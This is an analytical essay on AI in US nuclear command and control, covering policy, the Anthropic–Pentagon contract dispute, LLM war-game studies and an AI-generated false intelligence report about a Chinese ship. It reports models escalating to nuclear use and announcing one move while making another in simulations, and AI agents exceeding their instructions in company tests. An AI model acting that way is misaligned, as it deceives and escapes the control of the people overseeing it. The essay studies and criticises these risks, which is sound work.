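Jon Wolfsthal, who directs work on global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, has said that the Pentagon has no standing guidance on AI in NC3. Taken literally, this is too strong, because Cotton told the CSIS audience about writing an authoritative document on the do's and don'ts of AI for Strategic Command. But that document covers only Strategic Command, while the armed services buy and maintain the equipment. About 68 per cent of the NC3 architecture lies within the Air Force.

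The US government has also made general promises of human control, though their terms have varied. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations, which Shanahan quotes, France, Britain and the United States undertook to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In October 2024 the Biden administration applied that formula to AI, in guidance that accompanied a presidential memorandum, NSM-25. The word "informing" matters because it covers the sensors and analysts that supply a president with information, and a false warning does its damage at that stage, before anyone gives an order.

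Later promises are narrower. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 protects "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's nuclear decisions, meaning that a person must act for a launch to happen. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a senior defence official promised a human in the loop on all decisions about whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise clearly covers the information on which the president would act. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, argues in the same article that a person in the loop is not enough, because what matters is how far AI will influence that person.

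President Trump changed the policy in June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 and its guidance. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons. Trump also ordered a classified annex and a new policy on AI in national security systems, both within 90 days, and either could restore the lost wording without the public seeing it. On the public record, Wolfsthal's complaint still largely holds. The government has promised that a person will decide, but it has published no department-wide guidance on which parts of NC3 may use AI or what tests the AI must pass.

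Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop section 1638, presents it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as a guarantee that final authorisation stays under human control. The provision's text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, is weaker. It states that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", but contains no explicit ban or penalty.

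In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban using AI to target nuclear weapons. The corresponding House bill gave the Pentagon more freedom, and Liang considered the Senate's rules far from certain to pass.

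Whether a safeguard is written into law matters more than it used to. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a strategy titled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). He wanted an "AI-first" force and called the transformation a race. The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. There is no public sign that the board has waived a nuclear safeguard, but it appears to have the power to waive a testing rule that exists only as Pentagon policy.

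The Pentagon answers worries that AI will weaken human control by saying that responsibility for its lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", according to a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But an officer with 90 seconds and one screen could be fully responsible for a decision and have almost no control over it. Many critics want meaningful human control, a disputed standard requiring that the person who approves an action has the time, information and authority to refuse. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Liang points out has lacked a clear definition. Trump's memorandum called for a new version of the directive by early September.

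### "Our adversaries are automating, so we must"

In August 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported Cotton as saying that American forces prohibit AI from authorising nuclear operations, though China and Russia may not. "May" was the right word. Trump's 2026 memorandum is more definite, and accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The public text gives no examples. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

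1. China and Russia are bringing AI into their military systems with weaker human control.
2. This will give them an advantage that matters in a nuclear crisis.
3. The United States can cancel the advantage only by using AI in the same way.
4. American AI will do more good than harm even if the military adopts it at its rivals' pace.

The claim about rivals is plausible for ordinary military forces, but there is much less public evidence for it in nuclear command. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state, including the United States, intended to integrate AI directly into NC3, though indirect use in neighbouring systems was "all but certain". China has been building early-warning satellites and radars, and the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a move towards launch on warning. AI might speed up such a system, but wanting faster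 warning is different from letting software decide. China, the United States, Britain and France have all said that people must take part in nuclear decisions. Russia is not on The Philadelphia Inquirer's list of countries that have made this promise.

Correll's "possibly existential advantage" makes most sense in a conventional war, where finding and hitting the other side's ships first could decide the outcome. Nuclear deterrence depends less on speed, because a faster rival gains little unless it can destroy the other side's submarines at sea or cut them off from anyone who could give them orders.

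The argument that the United States must copy its rivals seems even weaker. If Russia let unreliable software launch its missiles, that software's mistakes would endanger everyone, and an American copy could make mistakes of its own. Sturdier communications would be a better response, since they would let a president wait before deciding whether to launch. Copying a rival is more reasonable in conventional war, where a staff that takes hours to plan an attack could lose to one that takes minutes.

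Deploying AI quickly also conflicts with making sure it is reliable. In his memorandum, Trump asks for advanced models to be available "without delay" and for rigorous testing before anyone relies on them. Officials can reasonably answer that armed forces learn by using a tool, and that waiting for perfect software would mean never adopting it. Learning through use works for supply schedules, where errors are common, visible and usually survivable, but it is too dangerous for a nuclear warning system.

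The argument that a country must adopt military AI because its rival is doing so is much stronger for the armed forces in general than for nuclear command, and officials do not always say which they mean. A Chinese officer could make the same argument, quoting Hegseth's memorandum as proof that the Americans are automating. Shanahan warns that even the perception that a state is putting AI into nuclear command could be destabilising.

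### Perimeter and the American "dead hand"

The best-known example of nuclear automation by a rival is Perimeter, the semi-automated Soviet retaliation system. Its nickname, Dead Hand, makes it sound more automatic than it probably was. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leadership would activate the system in a crisis. If Perimeter later passed launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker, they could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the missiles below. Hoffman writes that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but did not adopt it.

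A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand", was still on duty. It is not publicly known whether Russia has since added modern AI to it. In July 2025 the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev reminded Trump of the "Dead Hand" during an online quarrel, and the next day Trump announced that he was repositioning two nuclear submarines.

Perimeter is weak evidence that rivals are handing nuclear decisions to AI. It dates from the 1980s, and if Hoffman is right, officers made the final decision.

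Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, proposed a comparable system for the United States in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles might leave a president too little time to decide, so the country might need an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces". People would choose the responses in advance, and the system would detect when to carry them out. As worded, the proposal would automate more than Perimeter did in Hoffman's account, in which officers had to launch the rockets.

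The proposal for an American dead hand met strong resistance. Luke O'Brien argued against reviving the idea in *Whither Skynet?* (2019). Shanahan, who was running the Pentagon's AI centre at the time, also rejected it. He was enthusiastic about military AI in general but described nuclear command as the one area that gave him pause.

An automatic retaliation system would have to act either before or after the first warheads landed, and both options have serious drawbacks. If it acted before, it would depend on warning sensors, and there would be no officer to question a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. If it acted after, it would mostly duplicate what submarines can already do, since the United States has a line of succession and flying command posts from which survivors could send the order. Supporters could answer that an enemy might hope to kill or cut off everyone with the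 authority to order retaliation, and that an automatic response would remove that hope. This is a serious point, but better communications and more dispersed successors would be the first remedy. The system would add something only if those failed, and by then nobody would be left to correct it.

People who want more AI in nuclear planning do not necessarily want a system that retaliates automatically. Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that the Department of War should use large language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. Peters still thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

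### A hypothetical missile attack and a real contract

The scenario of an incoming missile and no time to think came up again in 2026, in a dispute over a software contract. Anthropic had signed an agreement worth up to 200 million dollars with the Pentagon the previous summer, and Claude was the first model of its kind on the department's classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Neither limit was specifically about nuclear weapons. Hegseth's January order, however, called for suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

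Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, led the negotiations and put a scenario to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, dates the exchange to early December 2025 and describes a scenario in which hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer dates it to January and describes a nuclear attack with an intercontinental ballistic missile. In both accounts, Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to stop the attack, and people on the government's side say Amodei answered that officials could contact the company.

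Anthropic called that account "patently false". A spokesman told Albergotti that every version of the contract language the company had proposed would have allowed missile defence. The public cannot verify what Amodei said, because the account comes from anonymous sources and the denial comes from the company. The claim about the contract is easier to check, because the drafts presumably still exist and a court could read them.

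Michael's question has its answer built into its assumptions, like the ticking bomb scenario in debates about torture. It assumes that Claude can stop the missile, that nothing else can, and that Anthropic's restriction stands in the way. None of this is obvious. Existing missile defences run on purpose-built software. A contract cannot halt a program in the middle of an attack, although a model trained to refuse certain tasks might, and a general could fairly worry about that. Autonomy is also unusually easy to justify in missile defence, because the target is a machine on its way to kill people. Accepting it there would not commit anyone to accepting a drone that chooses its own human targets, yet the Pentagon was asking for every lawful use.

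The government's better argument was that the military depended on a supplier that could restrict or withdraw its technology. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir, a defence contractor that supplied Claude to the military, about the model's role in the raid. Albergotti reports that an alarmed Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having expressed concern. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how defence leaders realised that Anthropic had become indispensable and that they could lose access to its technology. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," a Pentagon official told Albergotti. A commander in battle does not want to check orders against a supplier's list of forbidden uses or worry that the software might stop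 working.

That worry is reasonable, but it covers two kinds of supplier. A company that can shut down its software during an operation is a military weakness, even if the company is friendly, because an enemy might steal that ability. A company that declines to sell its software for certain purposes is only setting conditions of sale, and the Pentagon had other suppliers it could turn to. Officials said OpenAI, Google and xAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard for unclassified work, and that xAI had also signed a classified agreement. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, as saying the solution was to cancel the contract.

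Amodei argued that current AI was not reliable enough to power autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI could do. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had already said that the department had no interest in conducting mass domestic surveillance or deploying autonomous weapons. If so, the restrictions would have ruled out little that it wanted to do at the time. The department wanted to decide on such uses itself, and Anthropic did not trust it to do so. The company said that the Pentagon's compromise wording would have let officials disregard the safeguards whenever they chose.

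Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply its technology, and also to label it a supply-chain risk and exclude it from defence work. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the military cannot do without Claude and the second that Claude is too dangerous to use. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

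Courts have disagreed about whether the designations were lawful. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

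By then Trump had made the Pentagon's argument general policy. The June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. For NC3, a ban on unapproved changes is sensible, because even a well-meant update could break something. But it also means a supplier who finds a dangerous fault must persuade officials to approve a fix before making it. And if suppliers must accept every lawful use, they can no longer refuse to let their models help choose nuclear targets, a use the Senate committee's proposed ban would still allow.

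## What have simulated crises and a real near miss shown?

Language models that play national leaders in war games often escalate, and some use nuclear weapons, though how often depends heavily on the game's design. The best-known real case, a false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026, was a simpler failure. A chatbot got the ship's cargo wrong, and nobody noticed until American aircraft were in the air.

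### Early games between language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. In each simulation, one model controlled eight invented nations for 14 days. Every day it chose each nation's actions from a list of 27, from negotiating to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Some simulations opened with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

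All five models escalated, often suddenly and without an obvious pattern. Nuclear attacks were rare, and the raw version of GPT-4 was the most likely to launch them. One of its stated reasons was "We have it! Let's use it." These models are long out of date, but the study still shows how much results depend on scoring. It scored each action, with −2 for de-escalation and 60 for a nuclear attack. A nuclear attack should count for far more than a friendly gesture, but on this scale it takes 30 friendly gestures to cancel one attack, so a rising average may come from a few extreme actions rather than a general drift towards war.

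Escalation was also fairly easy to reduce. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) added two simple, non-technical interventions to the war game from a recent study, and escalation fell substantially. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security work were premature, since the American government was already using them and could learn to manage the problem. This seems half right, because an organisation that sets up its software carefully can probably make it less aggressive. But if small changes can lower escalation that much, other small changes might raise it, and a hurried analyst could make them without noticing.

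### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate game with newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers, loosely based on the Cold War. One had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader inclined to take risks.

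On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, picking from 30 actions based on the "escalation ladder" of Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who pictured conflict as rungs from diplomatic protest up to all-out nuclear war. Payne numbered the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions. To imitate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and notified only the side that had chosen it.

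Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against its own copy. This is how many of those sides reached each level:

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signals, such as alerts | 14 (100%) | 14 (100%) | 13 (93%) |
| Use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | 12 (86%) | 11 (79%) | 9 (64%) |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 9 (64%) | 4 (29%) | 5 (36%) |
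| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 (7%) | 2 (14%) |

News coverage widely repeated a figure of 95%, usually as the share of games in which the models used nuclear weapons. In the paper, it is the share of games in which both sides sent nuclear signals, which a side could do by putting its forces on alert. The table shows that 32 of the 42 sides reached the level of tactical nuclear use. Since each game had two sides, at least 16 of the 21 games (76%) must have reached that level.

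Even that may overstate how many weapons the models fired. Payne's scale ranks threatening a strategic strike (850) above using a tactical weapon (450), so a side that went straight to the threat would apparently count as having passed tactical use without firing anything.

All-out war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule raised an already extreme choice to the top of the escalation ladder. One of the paper's footnotes presents a simulated accident as a decision, describing GPT-5.2 as having chosen all-out war in a game where, according to the main text, it had chosen a smaller nuclear campaign.

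Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline, which seemed to matter a great deal. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 went beyond the tactical level on only one of the six sides it played and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it went beyond that level every time and won six of eight games. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

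If this pattern is real, a model that looks cautious in a safety test without time pressure might give much more aggressive advice in an actual crisis, when time is short. But the evidence is limited. Claude and GPT-5.2 played only three games against each other in each condition. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines were built into particular scenarios, so it is unclear whether the models were reacting to the deadline or to other details of the scenario.

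The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning. Claude justified one large escalation by writing that otherwise "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". GPT-5.2 described a nuclear campaign as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini called its reputation for unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait". Payne takes such passages as signs of sophisticated strategic thought, including an ability to reason about what an opponent believes.

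Some of this reasoning, however, repeats the instructions. The briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and, in the scenarios about a rising power, stated that the opportunity might not come again. Reasoning about windows of opportunity then appeared in all of those games, and Payne counts it as support for a theory that rising powers take risks. That support is weak if the model was repeating its briefing. A model's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to what produced its choice.

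The evidence of deception is better because it comes from comparing what the models announced with what they did. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but in the middle of the escalation ladder, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. However, the models had to choose a signal and an action separately on every turn, so the option of deceiving an opponent was always apparent.

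The most worrying result may be that no model made a concession in any of the 21 games, although eight of the 30 available actions involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest thing the models did was return to their starting positions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

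A simpler explanation is that the rules of the game rewarded escalation, which human players might well have noticed too. Every game had a winner, and a side could win by launching a nuclear attack. In reality, a leader who did this to a country with a second-strike capability would probably lose most of their own cities within the hour.

### Asking the same question five times

A second study from 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, who work at CSIS and the AI testing company Scale AI, replaced the long game with single multiple-choice questions. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, and put every version to eight American and Chinese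 models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Threats were more common, at 8% to 22%. A model that readily suggests nuclear threats could still do harm, because a real threat might frighten the other side into acting first.

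GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, yet the results differ greatly. One reason is that a game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. If the chance were 2% on each turn, the chance of at least one use over 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, would be 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. That is still well short of the 64% in the table. The rest of the difference presumably arises because each turn in a game follows from earlier ones, while each benchmark question starts afresh. By the tenth turn, a model may be losing a war against an opponent who has already made nuclear threats.

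The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs of an escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that a second attempt might have produced the opposite advice. Consistency did not guarantee caution, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

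Changing the country that the models advised affected their answers more than changing the wording did. They recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. China's rate was just below Britain's. Some of these differences may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a small sample of longer answers, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The models could mislead American analysts who used them to predict Chinese behaviour, since their answers might follow China's declared policy too literally.

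The wording had a smaller effect. When the researchers added that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, nuclear recommendations rose by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The rates for the other five models did not change significantly. Jensen and colleagues also mention earlier work in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

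A fixed list of options can also make a model appear less open to cooperation than it is. On arms control, models could only cooperate or refuse, and GLM and Gemini refused about 70% of the time. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of these questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and every time proposed conditional cooperation, which is what most real arms control consists of.

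### What human players do

Neither study included human players, so neither shows that language models are more aggressive than the people they would advise. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, and it is, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But few real leaders have faced a crisis as severe as those in the game, and the game, unlike a real crisis, awarded points for winning.

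Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a war-gaming programme at the Hoover Institution in California, has helped to run games that allow a better comparison of models with people. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then asked language models to simulate the teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed on strategy, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them significantly. The game had no nuclear options, so it does not show whether models are readier than people to use nuclear weapons.

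*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports an earlier war game with 580 players. Some teams learned of a weakness in their own nuclear command system, and some could use a cyberattack against the enemy's. Teams with the weakness were more inclined to automate their forces or let lower-ranking commanders launch, but they did not rush to fire first, contrary to a common theory. Teams that trusted their cyberattack were more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear weapons. Even without advice from a machine, the players created some of the conditions that make machine error dangerous.

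Schneider told Politico in 2025 that "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation." This fits Payne's games, in which no side conceded anything, but it fits the benchmark less well, because Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers there, more than any other model. It might be fairer to say that models can recommend restraint at the start of a crisis, but that nobody has yet shown they can reliably find a way out of one that is already going badly.

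### From the game to the command post

A language model loses nothing real if its invented country is destroyed in one of these experiments. Human players are in much the same position, although they can imagine their families in the target area, and experts may worry about looking reckless in front of colleagues. The lack of real stakes is a reason to be cautious about every war game, but it affects predictions about how a real president would act more than comparisons between games.

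The models also change faster than researchers can study them. Companies have since replaced all three models in Payne's games, and Jensen and colleagues warn that their findings apply only to the versions they tested. Newer models may be more capable without being safer, and they may not behave as the old ones did. Researchers therefore need to repeat the tests, ideally on the complete system that a military uses, including its instructions and documents.

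A more basic objection is that games with a language model as president test an arrangement no country is known to have adopted, in which the model decides on a nuclear launch. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of that decision. The results matter mainly for models used as advisers, for example in drafting options for a planning staff or predicting what China will do next. None of these experiments measured whether such advice would change an officer's mind. A staff might reject a suggested nuclear threat at once, or might start to treat it as a normal option.

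### The Chinese ship

The false report about the Chinese ship was an ordinary error in staff work, and a language model did not have to be aggressive to cause it. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts in detail what CNN's sources described.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the ship, using intelligence related to its cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intelligence from intercepted communications or other electronic signals, and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials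 looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the mistake.

The second use of AI, to rewrite the chatbot's answer as a report in the usual format, may have done as much damage as the first. It added no evidence, but it removed the most obvious sign that the answer needed checking. Someone who sees a chatbot's answer on a colleague's screen can ask where it came from, but someone who reads it in a standard report may assume that a colleague has already asked. Mixing public and secret sources probably made things worse, because few readers could have traced every claim to its source.

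CNN's four sources do not all support every part of the story:

| Part of the story | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| A false report led American forces to prepare an interception | Four anonymous sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| The episode "almost started a war" | One of the four |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not find out |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government system | CNN could not find out |

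The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately reply to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times. Officials often refuse to discuss secret operations, so their silence is weak evidence either way. Four people gave similar accounts, which is decent evidence that something like this happened, though they may have learned some of it from one another.

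Headlines emphasized the most dramatic claim. The headline on Campbell's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (2026) attributes the claim to a report but omits that the talk of a near-war came from one anonymous person. "Almost" is hard to test, but for a war to start, the boarding would have had to go ahead and turn violent, China would have had to respond with force, and both governments would have had to let the fighting escalate.

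In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days before the two governments resolved the dispute through diplomacy.

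China's navy is far stronger now than it was then, and in spring 2026 American forces were already fighting a war in the region, so a violent boarding may have been more dangerous than these precedents suggest. But the boarding party would presumably have found no nuclear components, and its search would have exposed the mistake within hours and given Washington a strong reason to apologise. A false missile warning, by contrast, can lead to a launch before anyone learns the truth.

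The possible route to human extinction that Biddle suggested in The Intercept has two more steps, a nuclear war and then the death of everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps had a one in five chance of following from the one before. The chance of war would then be 1 in 125, and the chance of extinction about 1 in 3,000. One in five is probably too high for most of the steps, especially the last, since many people would probably survive even a terrible nuclear war between the United States and China. A 1 in 125 chance of war is far from "almost", but it would still be a shocking risk to run because of an unchecked report, particularly if such reports became common.

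The Yinhe case also shows that American intelligence could make this kind of mistake without AI. AI adds speed and volume. One analyst can now produce a polished report that might once have taken several people, any of whom might have spotted an error. CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. People who could check it may also be scarce. Shanahan has described targeting as a career field that withered during two decades of counterterrorism, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. As early as 2017, Shanahan could barely find people for such jobs.

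People caught this error, which is some comfort to those who rely on a human in the loop. But they caught it very late, and one case doesn't show how often such checks work.

### Calls for an investigation

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for the incident to be referred to inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American government departments. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter to Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The senators wanted a guarantee that no intelligence report in circulation contains AI errors, especially any report that might prompt action against "a nuclear-armed adversary". Neither AI nor human analysts could meet that standard if it were taken literally. A rule requiring someone to check the original sources before aircraft take off would be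 easier to enforce. The senators also blamed the administration's decision to revoke NSM-25, and a Pentagon strategy that in their view treats safeguards as obstacles to speed.

The letter was cautiously worded, referring to a "potential" AI hallucination (the usual term for false information that a chatbot presents as fact) and to "a public report" of the aborted operation. According to IANS, the material the senators released does not independently establish what went wrong.

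The senators also asked about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the strike killed about 120 children, and press reports citing American officials blame it on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The strike was not part of a conflict between great powers, and its cause is disputed. Palantir, whose Maven system the military used to find targets, told critics there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

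In China, the state-run Global Times used the ship incident to argue for cooperation. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who wants the two countries to set up ways to prevent technical failures from growing into security crises. Shen thinks they could do this without sharing military models or sensitive data. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommends the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. Neither is a government official, and the article contains no statement from China's foreign ministry. Still, its call for talks is fairly mild for a newspaper known for its nationalism, especially in response to a planned boarding of a Chinese ship.

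A direct line between the two militaries could have helped if the boarding had gone ahead, but the first defence against this mistake is inside the American system. The senators asked investigators to find out whether AI-enabled targeting had failed seriously in other cases that have not become public. The answer would be more useful than further argument about the ship, because a single leaked story doesn't show how many false reports AI has produced, how many were caught early by analysts, or how many led to action that nobody has yet questioned.

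## How do technology leaders link loss of control to the race with China?

In September 2026, while the false report about the Chinese ship was in the news, several heads of American AI companies warned that people could lose control of AI and called for slower development. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has made this case in the most detail, wants American companies to slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and wants Washington to help protect that lead.

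### From an employees' letter to a plan

In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. Starting with tools made sense because two governments can hardly keep to a limit on AI research unless each can measure what the other is doing.

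Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it can increasingly help build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is that AI agents exceeded their instructions during tests at OpenAI and, less severely, at other companies including Anthropic. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

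Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Studying them for this purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show such behaviour, so he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

The September plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

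In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), Amodei writes that any slowdown in AI development must be "limited by the lead" that American companies hold, or else projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He expects those projects to run risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Even if they avoided losing control of their AI, he argues, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

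To protect the lead, Amodei asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also wants a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He wants action against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Amodei had already linked safety and leadership in a January essay. According to Semafor's summary, he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By September he was putting more emphasis on caution.

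At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. The speed limit, the most novel of these, would stop a company with a much more capable model from using it to improve future models, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The government could also block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

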